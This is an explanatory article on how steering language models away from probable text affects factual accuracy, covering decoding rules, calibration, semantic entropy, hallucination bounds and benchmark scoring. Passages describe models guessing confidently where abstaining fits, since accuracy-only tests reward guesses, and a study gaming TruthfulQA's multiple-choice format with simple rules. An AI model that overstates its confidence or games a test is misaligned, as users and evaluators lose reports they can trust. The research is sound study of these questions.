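# Does steering a language model away from probable text improve or harm factual accuracy?

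## What it means to steer a model away from probable text

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding rule picks one token, and the program adds it to the text and repeats the process. The simplest rule always picks the most probable token. Many methods steer the model away from probable text by adding randomness, barring predictable words, subtracting a second prediction, or asking in the prompt for something less generic. People often use these methods to get livelier prose, but there are plausible arguments both that they improve factual accuracy and that they harm it.

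### From probabilities to words

The correct continuation of "The inventor who patented the first practical telephone was" is "Alexander Graham Bell". The table gives invented probabilities for a mediocre model that assigns probability to only five tokens; a real model would spread some probability over many thousands more. "Elisha" begins the name of Bell's rival, Elisha Gray, and "a" begins a description such as "a Scottish-born teacher".

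| Next token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | 0.35 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Alexander | 0.30 | 1.74 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Bell | 0.20 | 2.32 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Elisha | 0.10 | 3.32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0 |
| a | 0.05 | 4.32 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 |

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a token's probability. With base-2 logarithms it is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. The token "a" is half as probable as "Elisha", so its surprisal is exactly one bit higher. Entropy is the average surprisal, with each token weighted by its probability. Here it is 2.06 bits, about the same as if the model gave four tokens equal probability. A model that put all its probability on one token would have an entropy of zero.

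Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so this model writes "Thomas" and presumably then "Edison". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T before the draw and rescales the results to add up to 1. Values of T above 1 flatten the distribution, and values below 1 sharpen it. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, the model always selects the highest-probability token at temperature 0, though small variations between runs remain possible.

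Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, adds tokens in order of probability until their total reaches at least p, then samples only from those tokens. With p at 0.8, it keeps the first three tokens, because the first two total only 0.65 and the third brings the total to 0.85. An older rule, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens instead. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, that a fixed number can cut off good candidates when the distribution is flat and let in bad ones when it is sharp.

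Nucleus sampling also shows that "away from probable text" needs a baseline. It moves the output towards less probable words compared with greedy decoding, but towards more probable words compared with plain sampling, because it excludes the least probable words. An experiment that finds nucleus sampling "more accurate" could therefore support either side of the argument, depending on the baseline.

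### Four operations under one name

Flattening the distribution is the mildest operation. Temperature changes the tokens' probabilities but never their ranking, so "Thomas" is still the most likely token at temperature 2. "Elisha" rises from 10% to 15%, and the two tokens that lead to Bell fall slightly, from a combined 50% to 47%.

Excluding the top token is more drastic. If "Thomas" is excluded and the remaining probabilities are rescaled, the tokens "Alexander" and "Bell" together hold 77% of the probability. This helps only because the top token was wrong. Suppose the sentence continues to the year of the patent, and the model gives "1876", which is right, a probability of 0.90 and ten other years 0.01 each. Excluding the top token now guarantees an error. Flattening does harm here too, since at temperature 2 the chance of writing "1876" drops from 90% to 49%. A designer could prevent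 the error by switching the rule off wherever the distribution has a sharp peak. But that would also leave false tokens in place when the peak is on a falsehood, because the distribution has the same shape in both cases.

Subtracting a second prediction is the idea behind contrastive decoding. The program runs two predictions side by side, a better one (the expert) and a worse one (the amateur), and favours tokens that the expert rates more highly than the amateur does. Wang and colleagues give the general form as

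softmax(z⁺ + α(z⁺ − z⁻)),

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the raw scores of the expert and the amateur, α sets the strength of the correction, and softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the expert's figure for each token by the ratio of expert to amateur, raised to the power α, and rescales. Suppose that the amateur gives "Thomas" 0.50, "Alexander" 0.15, "Bell" 0.10, "Elisha" 0.05 and "a" 0.20. With α = 1, "Thomas" falls from 35% to 17% and "Alexander" rises from 30% to 41%, so even a greedy choice now goes to Bell. The gain depends entirely on the amateur being more drawn to Edison than the expert is. An amateur with the opposite leaning would push the output towards Edison.

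Changing the prompt, for example by adding "avoid the obvious answer" or asking for five different answers at once, makes the model compute a new distribution but leaves the decoding rule unchanged. Wang and colleagues separate prompting from decoding for this reason. The distinction matters when reading experiments because a prompt can change what the model writes about as well as which words it uses.

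The four operations use different information. Flattening and excluding only adjust numbers that the model has already produced. If those numbers contain no hint that Bell is right, neither operation can supply one. Subtraction brings in a second set of numbers, which may come from a smaller model, from the same model without a supplied document, or from one of the model's own earlier layers (the successive stages of its computation). Using an earlier layer adds no outside knowledge, but it does add information that the final probabilities alone do not reveal. A prompt adds facts if its text contains them, as a pasted encyclopedia article does. An instruction such as "be less generic" adds none, though it may still bring out knowledge that the model did not use with the original wording.

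### The probability of a token, a sentence and an answer

So far "probable" has meant a probable next token. A whole sentence has a probability too, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the words before it:

P(w₁, …, w_T | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(w_T | prompt, w₁, …, w_T₋₁).

The likeliest first token need not begin the likeliest sentence. Suppose that after "Thomas" the model gives "Edison" 0.70, "Alva Edison" 0.25 and "Watson" (Bell's assistant) 0.05, and that after "Alexander" it gives "Graham Bell" 0.90 and plain "Bell" 0.10. The leading complete continuations are then:

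- "Alexander Graham Bell": 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27
- "Thomas Edison": 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.245
- "Bell" alone: 0.20
- "Thomas Alva Edison": 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875

Greedy decoding picks "Thomas" at the first step, so it misses the best continuation, which starts with a different word. Wang and colleagues describe this as its main drawback. Beam search reduces the problem by keeping several partial sentences at each step, and with two it would find "Alexander Graham Bell" here. However, it isn't guaranteed to find the most likely sentence, and it tends to produce repetitive text.

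The user wants to know who patented the telephone and does not care about the wording. An answer's probability is the sum over all the ways of phrasing it. "Alexander Graham Bell", "Alexander Bell" and "Bell" add up to 0.50, and the two Edison phrasings to about 0.33. This gap is much wider than the one between single sentences, which was 0.27 against 0.245. Wang and colleagues describe decoding as equivalent to selecting the most probable sequence. This is a standard way to set up the problem, but it is a poor target for a factual question because it penalises answers that can be worded in many ways. It also penalises length, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a long, correct description of Bell can be far less probable than a short false name.

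Drawing many samples and grouping them by meaning gives an estimate of each answer's total probability without listing every possible phrasing. In a hundred plain samples from this model, about fifty would name Bell straight away and about thirty-three would name Edison, so a majority vote would get the question right where greedy decoding gets it wrong. The vote benefits from randomness without relying on any single draw. This method fails if a common misconception has most of the probability across all wordings. It also assumes some degree of calibration, meaning a match between the model's probabilities and how often it is right.

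### What counts as accurate

Studies in this area often use "hallucination", the usual name for a fluent statement that is false or unsupported, for several different things they measure. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) separates two kinds. A factuality hallucination conflicts with the real world or cannot be verified against it. In one of the survey's examples, a response credits Edison with the telephone. A faithfulness hallucination departs from what the user supplied. In the survey's example, a document places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in "mountain ranges".

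Their broad notion of faithfulness also covers self-contradiction, as when a model derives 2x = 8 and concludes that x = 3, and failure to follow instructions. For example, a model asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish is unfaithful if it answers that the capital is Paris, even though the answer is true. Decoding experiments mostly use a narrower sense, agreement with a supplied document or image. Even in this sense, faithfulness can conflict with factual accuracy. If a document wrongly names Elisha Gray as the holder of the patent, a faithful summary is false, and a method that ties the model more closely to its documents will make it less accurate about the world. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) puts factual errors, logical contradictions and fabrications under one definition, so a "hallucination rate" is hard to interpret without knowing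 what the researchers counted.

The result also depends on whether a study measures accuracy per claim or per text. Suppose one setting produces a short biography with ten claims, nine of them true, and another produces a longer one with thirty claims, twenty-four of them true. The short biography is more accurate per claim (90% against 80%), but the long one contains more true claims (24 against 9) and more false ones (6 against 1). Methods that discourage generic phrasing can easily change how many claims a model makes, so a study that reports only one of these figures may have measured length or vagueness instead of accuracy.

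Refusals distort results in a similar way. A model that answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 45 right is 90% accurate on the questions it attempts and 45% accurate overall. If a new decoding setting makes it attempt all 100 and get 60 right, its accuracy on attempted questions falls to 60%, while its overall accuracy rises to 60%. This could happen in practice. Google Cloud advises users to try a higher temperature when a model's response is too generic, too short or a "fallback response", which suggests that it expects temperature to affect more than word choice.

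### Why the question is disputed

The first argument for steering a model away from the most probable text is about style. Wang and colleagues report that always maximizing probability often produces repetitive and overly predictable text, while human writing mixes likely words with unexpected ones. Readers' ratings can fall as text becomes too probable, a pattern researchers call the likelihood trap. These findings are not evidence about factual accuracy. To argue that steering improves accuracy, one must add that people repeat popular errors and models learn from what people write, so the most probable statement is sometimes a popular error.

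The opposing argument is that names, quantities and dates such as 1876 usually have one right value and many wrong ones, so when a model knows the fact, almost any departure from its top choice is a mistake. In a review of 30 studies, Lamba and colleagues list decoding strategies and probabilistic token selection among the factors behind hallucination when a model is running, but this doesn't establish which setting is better. Both arguments can be right about different tokens in the same sentence, so the question has to be settled by experiment.

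### Which models the evidence covers

Most of those experiments use open models, whose weights anyone can download, with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Researchers use open models partly out of necessity, because subtracting predictions requires the full list of probabilities, and subtracting an earlier layer requires access to the inside of the model. The makers of leading commercial models never offered access to the inside, and in 2026 they have been withdrawing much of the other access they did offer.

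OpenAI tells developers in *Using GPT-6* to remove the temperature, top-p and token-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning, the mode in which a model works through a problem before answering. Developers cannot switch reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they cannot use these settings with either model. The settings are available on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna when reasoning is switched off.

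Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values return an error. Anthropic also rejects requests that supply the opening words of the model's answer, so developers can't use that method to avoid a bad first token either.

Google deprecated the same three settings on July 21, 2026. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, its developer interface ignores them, and the company has announced that later generations will return an error. Google Cloud explains that the model "manages its own sampling for optimal results" and tells developers to remove the settings when they move to Gemini 4. A researcher who sets the temperature to 2 on Gemini 3.6 Flash gets no error message and no change in temperature, and could mistake the result for evidence that temperature does not matter.

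Token probabilities are disappearing from Gemini too, though the evidence is more scattered. Pydantic, which makes software for building on several companies' models, notes that Gemini 3.8 Flash rejects requests for them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reports getting none from those two models, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. Another thread there, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quotes an error message showing that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro don't return them either.

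Users of these commercial models can therefore often use only one of the four operations, changing the prompt. People who run open models themselves can still use the other three, and so can the companies, which choose sampling settings that their customers can no longer inspect.

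## How far low probability signals a factual error

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she announces a 30% chance, and likewise for every other probability she announces. Similarly, when a calibrated language model gives answers a probability of 0.2, 20% of them are right. In a calibrated model, low probability therefore signals error, and the error rate is one minus the probability. Calibration is a modest standard, though, because a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning also meets it, as Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

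### What calibration rules out

Suppose a question has several candidate answers, exactly one of them right. Answer i is right with probability pᵢ, and a decoding rule picks it with probability qᵢ. The expected accuracy of the rule is

q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ ≤ the largest pᵢ.

The q's add up to 1, so the left side is a weighted average of the p's and can't exceed the largest p. No rule can therefore do better than picking the top answer every time.

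The table covers all the questions on which a calibrated model assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to three answers. It applies some of the operations from the previous section to whole answers.

| Rule | Top answer | Second | Third | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 53% |
| Plain sampling | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 46% |
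| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 40% |
| Top answer excluded | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 25% |

Each step away from the top answer lowers accuracy unless the model has ranked the answers in the wrong order. Overconfidence alone isn't enough to reverse this. If the three answers are really right 45%, 35% and 20% of the time, the top one is still the best choice. But if the top answer is right only 25% of the time and the second 65%, excluding the top one raises accuracy from 25% to 51%.

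The other way to improve accuracy is to add new information, for example from a pasted document or a second prediction. This changes the probabilities, so the old maximum no longer applies.

Most tests of calibration check only the top answer, so they don't rule out that a less probable answer is right more often. If the top answer has probability 0.40 and is right 40% of the time, the second answer could in principle be right the other 60%. When the top answer is right more than half the time, no other answer can be right more often.

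### Answers, tokens and the choice of what to claim

The inequality is about whole answers, but decoding rules choose tokens. In the telephone example, greedy decoding produced Edison, which had a total probability of 0.33, although Bell had 0.50. If that model were calibrated, greedy decoding would be right 33% of the time on such questions and plain sampling about 37%. Sampling would do better even without miscalibration because the most likely token did not lead to the most likely answer. Picking the most likely answer would raise accuracy to 50%.

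The inequality also assumes a fixed question, whereas a model writing freely determines which claims it makes as it goes. *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a document about someone who lives with a dog. After "I live", the token "in" is more probable than "with". But the document mentions no place, so the model has to invent one after "in", and greedy decoding produces "I live in New York". The less probable "with" leads to "my dog", which the document supports. The inequality doesn't rule out this kind of gain, because the two sentences answer different questions. Nor does it rule out gains from a rule that makes a model vaguer or more willing to write "I don't know".

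### Tokens at the start of an error

Liu and colleagues also used Flan-T5 XL, a Google model, to compute the probability of each token in summaries where human annotators had marked the passages that the source document didn't support. Tokens that began an unsupported passage had an average probability of about 0.2, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for tokens outside such passages.

This result is old and indirect, and it concerns faithfulness rather than factual accuracy. Earlier models wrote the summaries, so the probabilities don't come from the models that made the mistakes. The spread around the averages was also wide, which Liu and colleagues attributed to noisy annotation and some unnatural text.

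One summarization program deleted any new token with a probability below 0.2 and tried another, backing up further if it had to. On news articles from the Newsroom collection, this raised greedy decoding's score on an automatic measure of faithfulness from 0.765 to 0.821, with smaller gains on two other collections. Avoiding improbable tokens therefore made the summaries more faithful, though it sometimes meant replacing a token a step or two earlier with a less probable one.

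A difference in average probability between errors and other tokens does little to identify which individual tokens are errors, because errors are rare. Suppose that 5% of tokens begin an error, and that 60% of those tokens and 15% of all others fall below a probability threshold. Then only about 17% of the tokens below the threshold begin an error.

A token can be improbable for many harmless reasons. A model asked to name a chemical element can choose among 118 correct answers, and if it spreads its probability evenly among them, each has a probability of less than 1% and a surprisal of almost 7 bits. Different wordings also divide the probability. If a sentence could equally well start with "He", "Bell" or "In", the model splits its probability three ways before stating any fact. A correct but rare name, such as "Elisha Gray", may start with an improbable token because more famous inventors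 take up much of the probability.

Grading can make the link between low probability and factual error look stronger than it is. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a valid answer can fail an exact-match test because the list of accepted answers omits it. Unusual wordings are the most likely to be omitted and are also improbable, so some low-probability "errors" may be correct answers.

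### Whole answers

The best evidence on short factual answers comes from *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025). They sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1, used a program to group the responses by meaning, and treated the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They compared confidence with accuracy on trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of maths problems, in more than 650 experiments on models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters.

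Nearly all the base models, which are trained only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Size made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Further training to follow instructions often made models overconfident (see the next section). Models were also poorly calibrated on the maths problems when they wrote out their reasoning first. Base models were then underconfident, as their most common answer to school-level problems was almost always right but made up well under 100% of their answers.

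Nobody trains base models to be calibrated about answers, so the result needs explaining. Nakkiran and colleagues start from a model that assigns 70% probability to its top answers but gets only 60% of them right. Shifting some probability away from every wording of those answers would lower the average surprisal of the correct text. Pretraining minimises that quantity, so it should make such an easy improvement. They prove that the top answer is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They conjecture, with partial proofs, that training actually finds these improvements. The conjecture requires the model to be able to predict, before its first token, how its answers will be distributed. That is plausible for a question about a capital city and much less so for a long calculation, which fits the results on maths.

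So when a base model answers a factual question directly, the inequality nearly applies in practice, and merely reshuffling the answers will probably not help.

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested whether the probability of a complete response predicts its correctness. They ran eight decoding methods on open models of up to 8 billion parameters, using tests of maths, code, science, medicine and instruction-following. Across different questions in the same test, more probable responses were usually more likely to be correct, most clearly in maths. Among responses to the same question, probability had no consistent relation to correctness. When they changed a method's settings to favour more probable text, accuracy fell about as often as it rose.

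This seems to conflict with good calibration, probably because the two studies measure different probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer, while Zenn and Geiping score one response, which may run to thousands of tokens. That score depends mostly on phrasing and length, and only slightly on the answer itself. It can still separate easy questions from hard ones, because models tend to answer easy questions correctly and in probable text. But a decoding rule chooses between continuations of a single prompt, and the probability of the whole text is a poor guide to which one is correct. Few of these tasks are pure fact recall, so the result applies only loosely to names and dates.

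Users of commercial models often can't see token probabilities and have to ask the model to state its confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested this on 200 multiple-choice questions, measuring calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, at 82.7%, but its calibration error was 0.115, compared with 0.059 for Claude Opus 4.6. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated confidence had little relation to whether its answers were right. These results don't show how well the same models' token probabilities are calibrated, because a stated confidence is itself generated text.

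### Semantic entropy: measuring uncertainty by meaning

If wording muddies the signal, one remedy is to remove the wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, do this in three steps. They sample about ten answers to a question. Another model then checks pairs of answers, and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. Finally, they compute the entropy over groups:

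semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × log P(group).

Suppose that four of ten samples read "Paris", three "It's Paris" and three "France's capital is Paris". Ordinary entropy over the strings is 1.57 bits, the same as for four answers of "Paris", three of "Rome" and three of "Berlin". Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, is zero in the first case and 1.57 bits in the second, so only semantic entropy distinguishes rephrasing from disagreement.

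Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.790 at separating wrong answers from right ones, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy is clearly better than ordinary entropy, but it still ranks about one in five of these pairs the wrong way round.

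Uncertainty is harder to measure in long-form text because a resampled sentence may change the subject. The second sentence of a biography might be about family in one sample and work in the next, which makes the model look uncertain when only the order of topics varies. To avoid this problem, Farquhar and colleagues broke GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, they generated questions that the claim would answer, sampled three new answers to each question, and computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. This method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. However, the test was small and used only one model, from 2023.

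The grouping step can wrongly separate answers that agree. When some samples gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" and others as "1 October 1998", the method flagged a correct answer. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) raises the further problem that small changes to a model can shift the sequence probabilities used in the calculation. A simpler version that only counts how many samples fall into each group works about as well and needs no probabilities. But a change to the model that alters its answers would also alter the counts.

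The more serious limit is that a model can give the same false answer ten times, in which case its semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and claim to detect only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with the random draw.

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested what signals such as low probability detect when 16 open models answer multiple-choice questions. They varied the prompt in ways that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. On Med-HALT, a medical test, Llama 2 13B Chat changed its choice on about 60% of the questions, while its overall accuracy barely changed. They also compared groups of answers by average perplexity, which is higher when a model gives the text lower probability. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, perplexity clearly differed between answers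 that were stable across prompts and those that weren't (p < 0.001), but not between right and wrong answers (p = 0.90).

Perplexity did track truth on the medical questions. The test also compares averages across models, which can hide a useful signal within each model. Still, the contrast makes sense, because an unstable answer is a good warning of error when the model is guessing, but a wrong answer that repeats a misconception common in the training text is stable and probable.

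### Why rare facts produce errors

Calibration helps in spotting errors, but a calibrated base model must also make some. Kalai and Vempala argue this for arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as a private person's birthday. Their argument uses an estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good that the share of items occurring exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new.

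Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there only once. About 20% of future birthday statements from the same sources will then be about people whose birthday never appeared. A calibrated model has to match those proportions, so about 20% of the birthday statements it generates must be new ones. It has no way of telling which new dates are true, and almost all possible dates are false. In general, leaving out some small correction terms,

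hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration.

This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". They compare writing true statements with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors when half are of each kind. A model can do the sorting by calling a statement valid if its probability is above a threshold. Without prompts, their bound is

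error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − V/E − δ,

where V and E are the numbers of valid and false statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration.

A model with no information about a person's birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date false. It therefore misclassifies the valid half of the sorting test, an error rate of 0.5. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

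The expected-accuracy inequality implies that when all dates are equally probable, every decoding rule has the same 1 in 365 chance of being right, so steering towards or away from probable text makes no difference. Only abstaining reduces the errors, and models often don't abstain. For example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as the true date is in autumn.

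Kalai and colleagues claim that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They agree that a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never invents anything, but it would predict ordinary text poorly and be badly calibrated, so their theorem doesn't cover it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also says that models can abstain when uncertain. Limiting the claim to base models narrows the theorem's reach, because the chatbots people use have gone through further training that often disturbs calibration.

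The theorem also does not account for every factual error. Language models are notorious for inventing references, yet books and articles are usually mentioned many times, on personal pages and in other people's reference lists, so few of them should count as one-off facts. Kalai and colleagues attribute invented references to models that store the information badly, which is a reasonable explanation but separate from the theorem.

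### Why models guess instead of abstaining

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) attribute hallucinations in trained chatbots to the way tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but over three-quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong, and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors.

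One remedy is to subtract points for errors and state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with a 75% chance of being right scores 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 on average, the same as abstaining.

They also tried to cut errors by generating two answers and abstaining if the model judged them inconsistent. The table shows the results on SimpleQA without any stated penalty. The shares of wrong answers follow from the reported scores, and the remaining responses are abstentions.

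| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

With the check, every model made fewer errors but also lost accuracy, so a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would score them all lower. Roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the answers that the check removed were wrong, so disagreement between a model's two answers was usually a sign of error in these recent commercial models. Of the answers that were kept because the model judged its two answers consistent, between 13% (Gemini 3 Pro) and 37% (Claude Opus 4.5) were still wrong.

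When the models were told the penalty for an error, they abstained more, and the check improved their scores in every condition. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state how much a mistake would matter, so a test that states this is less like ordinary use. The models were also still overconfident. With a stated penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero without the check and would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

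## When the model gives high probability to a false answer

Excluding a model's top answer improves accuracy only when that answer is false and a true one ranks close behind it. This is uncommon on average for base models answering short questions directly, because they are well calibrated. But a model can be well calibrated on average and still be regularly wrong and highly confident on some groups of questions. Researchers have traced such errors to several causes, which differ in how highly the model still ranks the true answer, and that ranking determines whether a decoding rule can select it.

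### Misconceptions that people repeat

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions on which imitating people leads to false answers. They cover 38 categories, including health, law and politics. One is about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Many people wrongly believe that this causes arthritis, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, answered that it might. A model that predicts human writing well should give that answer a high probability, because people often write it.

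The best model Lin and colleagues tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Within most families of models, the larger ones were less truthful. The same happened in a multiple-choice version, which compares the probabilities a model gives to listed true and false answers. When the researchers changed a few words in each question so that no misconception applied, larger models did better, as they usually do. The larger models had apparently learned both facts and misconceptions better.

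Lin and colleagues wrote many of the questions by trial and error, testing them on GPT-3 and dropping those it reliably got right, so GPT-3's score understates how well it would do on ordinary questions about misconceptions. They also counted as truthful any response that asserts nothing false, including "I have no comment".

The finding about size is out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that the base version of GPT-4 scored only slightly higher than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but that further training improved its score greatly. Scores for current models are hard to interpret. The questions and reference answers have been online since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them. Turner and Kurzeja also showed, in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), that a few simple rules could pick the right option in the multiple-choice version 79.6% of the time without using the question.

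Misconceptions are probably the strongest argument for steering away from probable text. It is well documented that cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis, so this fact is very likely in a model's training data, and the model may rank it second, behind the misconception. But a decoding rule cannot distinguish a question about knuckles from one about the capital of France, where the popular answer is correct.

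### Common associations that crowd out rarer ones

A model can also give high probability to a falsehood that nobody wrote. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, one model named Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute such errors to a frequent association (North Korea with its leader) overriding a short but decisive word ("singer").

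To test this, they trained models from scratch on statements made of randomly chosen tokens, so that they controlled exactly what each model had seen. The statements came in pairs that shared most of their tokens. A short distinguishing part determined the correct ending, and one ending appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. They measured

R = P(common ending | rare prompt) ÷ P(common ending | common prompt).

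If a model wrongly gives the common ending to 30% of the rare prompts and correctly gives it to 90% of the common ones, R is 0.30/0.90, or 0.33. Each doubling of the popularity ratio raised R by about the same amount, even though the training data contained no false statements. R rose in the same way with the size of the model and with the length of the shared text relative to the distinguishing part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing part is "North", one word out of seven.

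The curves from this artificial data also predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences about invented facts, with an average relative error of 8%. The curves must eventually flatten, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Every test item set a common statement against a rare one, so the result on size doesn't mean that larger models make more factual errors overall. For large commercial models, Zhang and colleagues offer only a few examples. In one, GPT-4o gave a 0% chance that a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box would be alive, but 50% when the prompt described the box's other contents at length.

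McCoy, Yao and colleagues measured models' bias toward probable text more directly in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One task was to decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one, even though the decoding procedure is the same and the prompt fully determines the answer in both cases. In a 2024 follow-up, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did much better overall but still decoded probable messages more accurately.

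A general preference for surprising words would not have helped GPT-4 produce the improbable messages, because each is a single string among an enormous number of equally improbable wrong ones. Correcting overshadowing requires a more specific change, such as giving extra weight to the neglected word. Zhang and colleagues try this with a form of contrastive decoding, one of the methods that subtract a less informed prediction.

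### Confident errors on facts the model knows

Language models sometimes give confident wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for these errors in open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They showed the model three worked examples and asked each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. If all six answers matched the reference answer, they counted the fact as known. They then asked the same question with a different introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and collected the cases where greedy decoding gave a wrong answer.

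The researchers measured certainty in three ways, the simplest being the probability of the answer's first token. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known facts had certainty scores above the threshold.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 56 prompts with more ordinary wording, which human raters had judged neutral. Even harmless instructions could make a model get a known fact wrong. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and "meticulously accurate". With the ordinary prompts, models got 4% to 5% of their known facts wrong on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 7% to 11% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The model's certainty was above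 the threshold in 9% to 43% of these errors, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of certainty.

That range is a share of the errors on known facts, so the share of all known facts is smaller. For Mistral-7B, using first-token probability, the share of errors was about 18% on TriviaQA and 40% on Natural Questions. Multiplying by the error rates gives roughly 1% and 4% of the facts the model knew.

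The threshold is also lenient. It was only 0.5 in one of the Mistral tests, and any threshold fitted to two overlapping groups will leave some errors on the wrong side. Two other results in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* are more convincing. In the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, about 20% of the errors on known facts had a probability of 0.9 or more. Confident errors also tended to recur. When the base Mistral made a confident error on a TriviaQA question under at least one of two introductions, it did so under both 28% of the time, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors.

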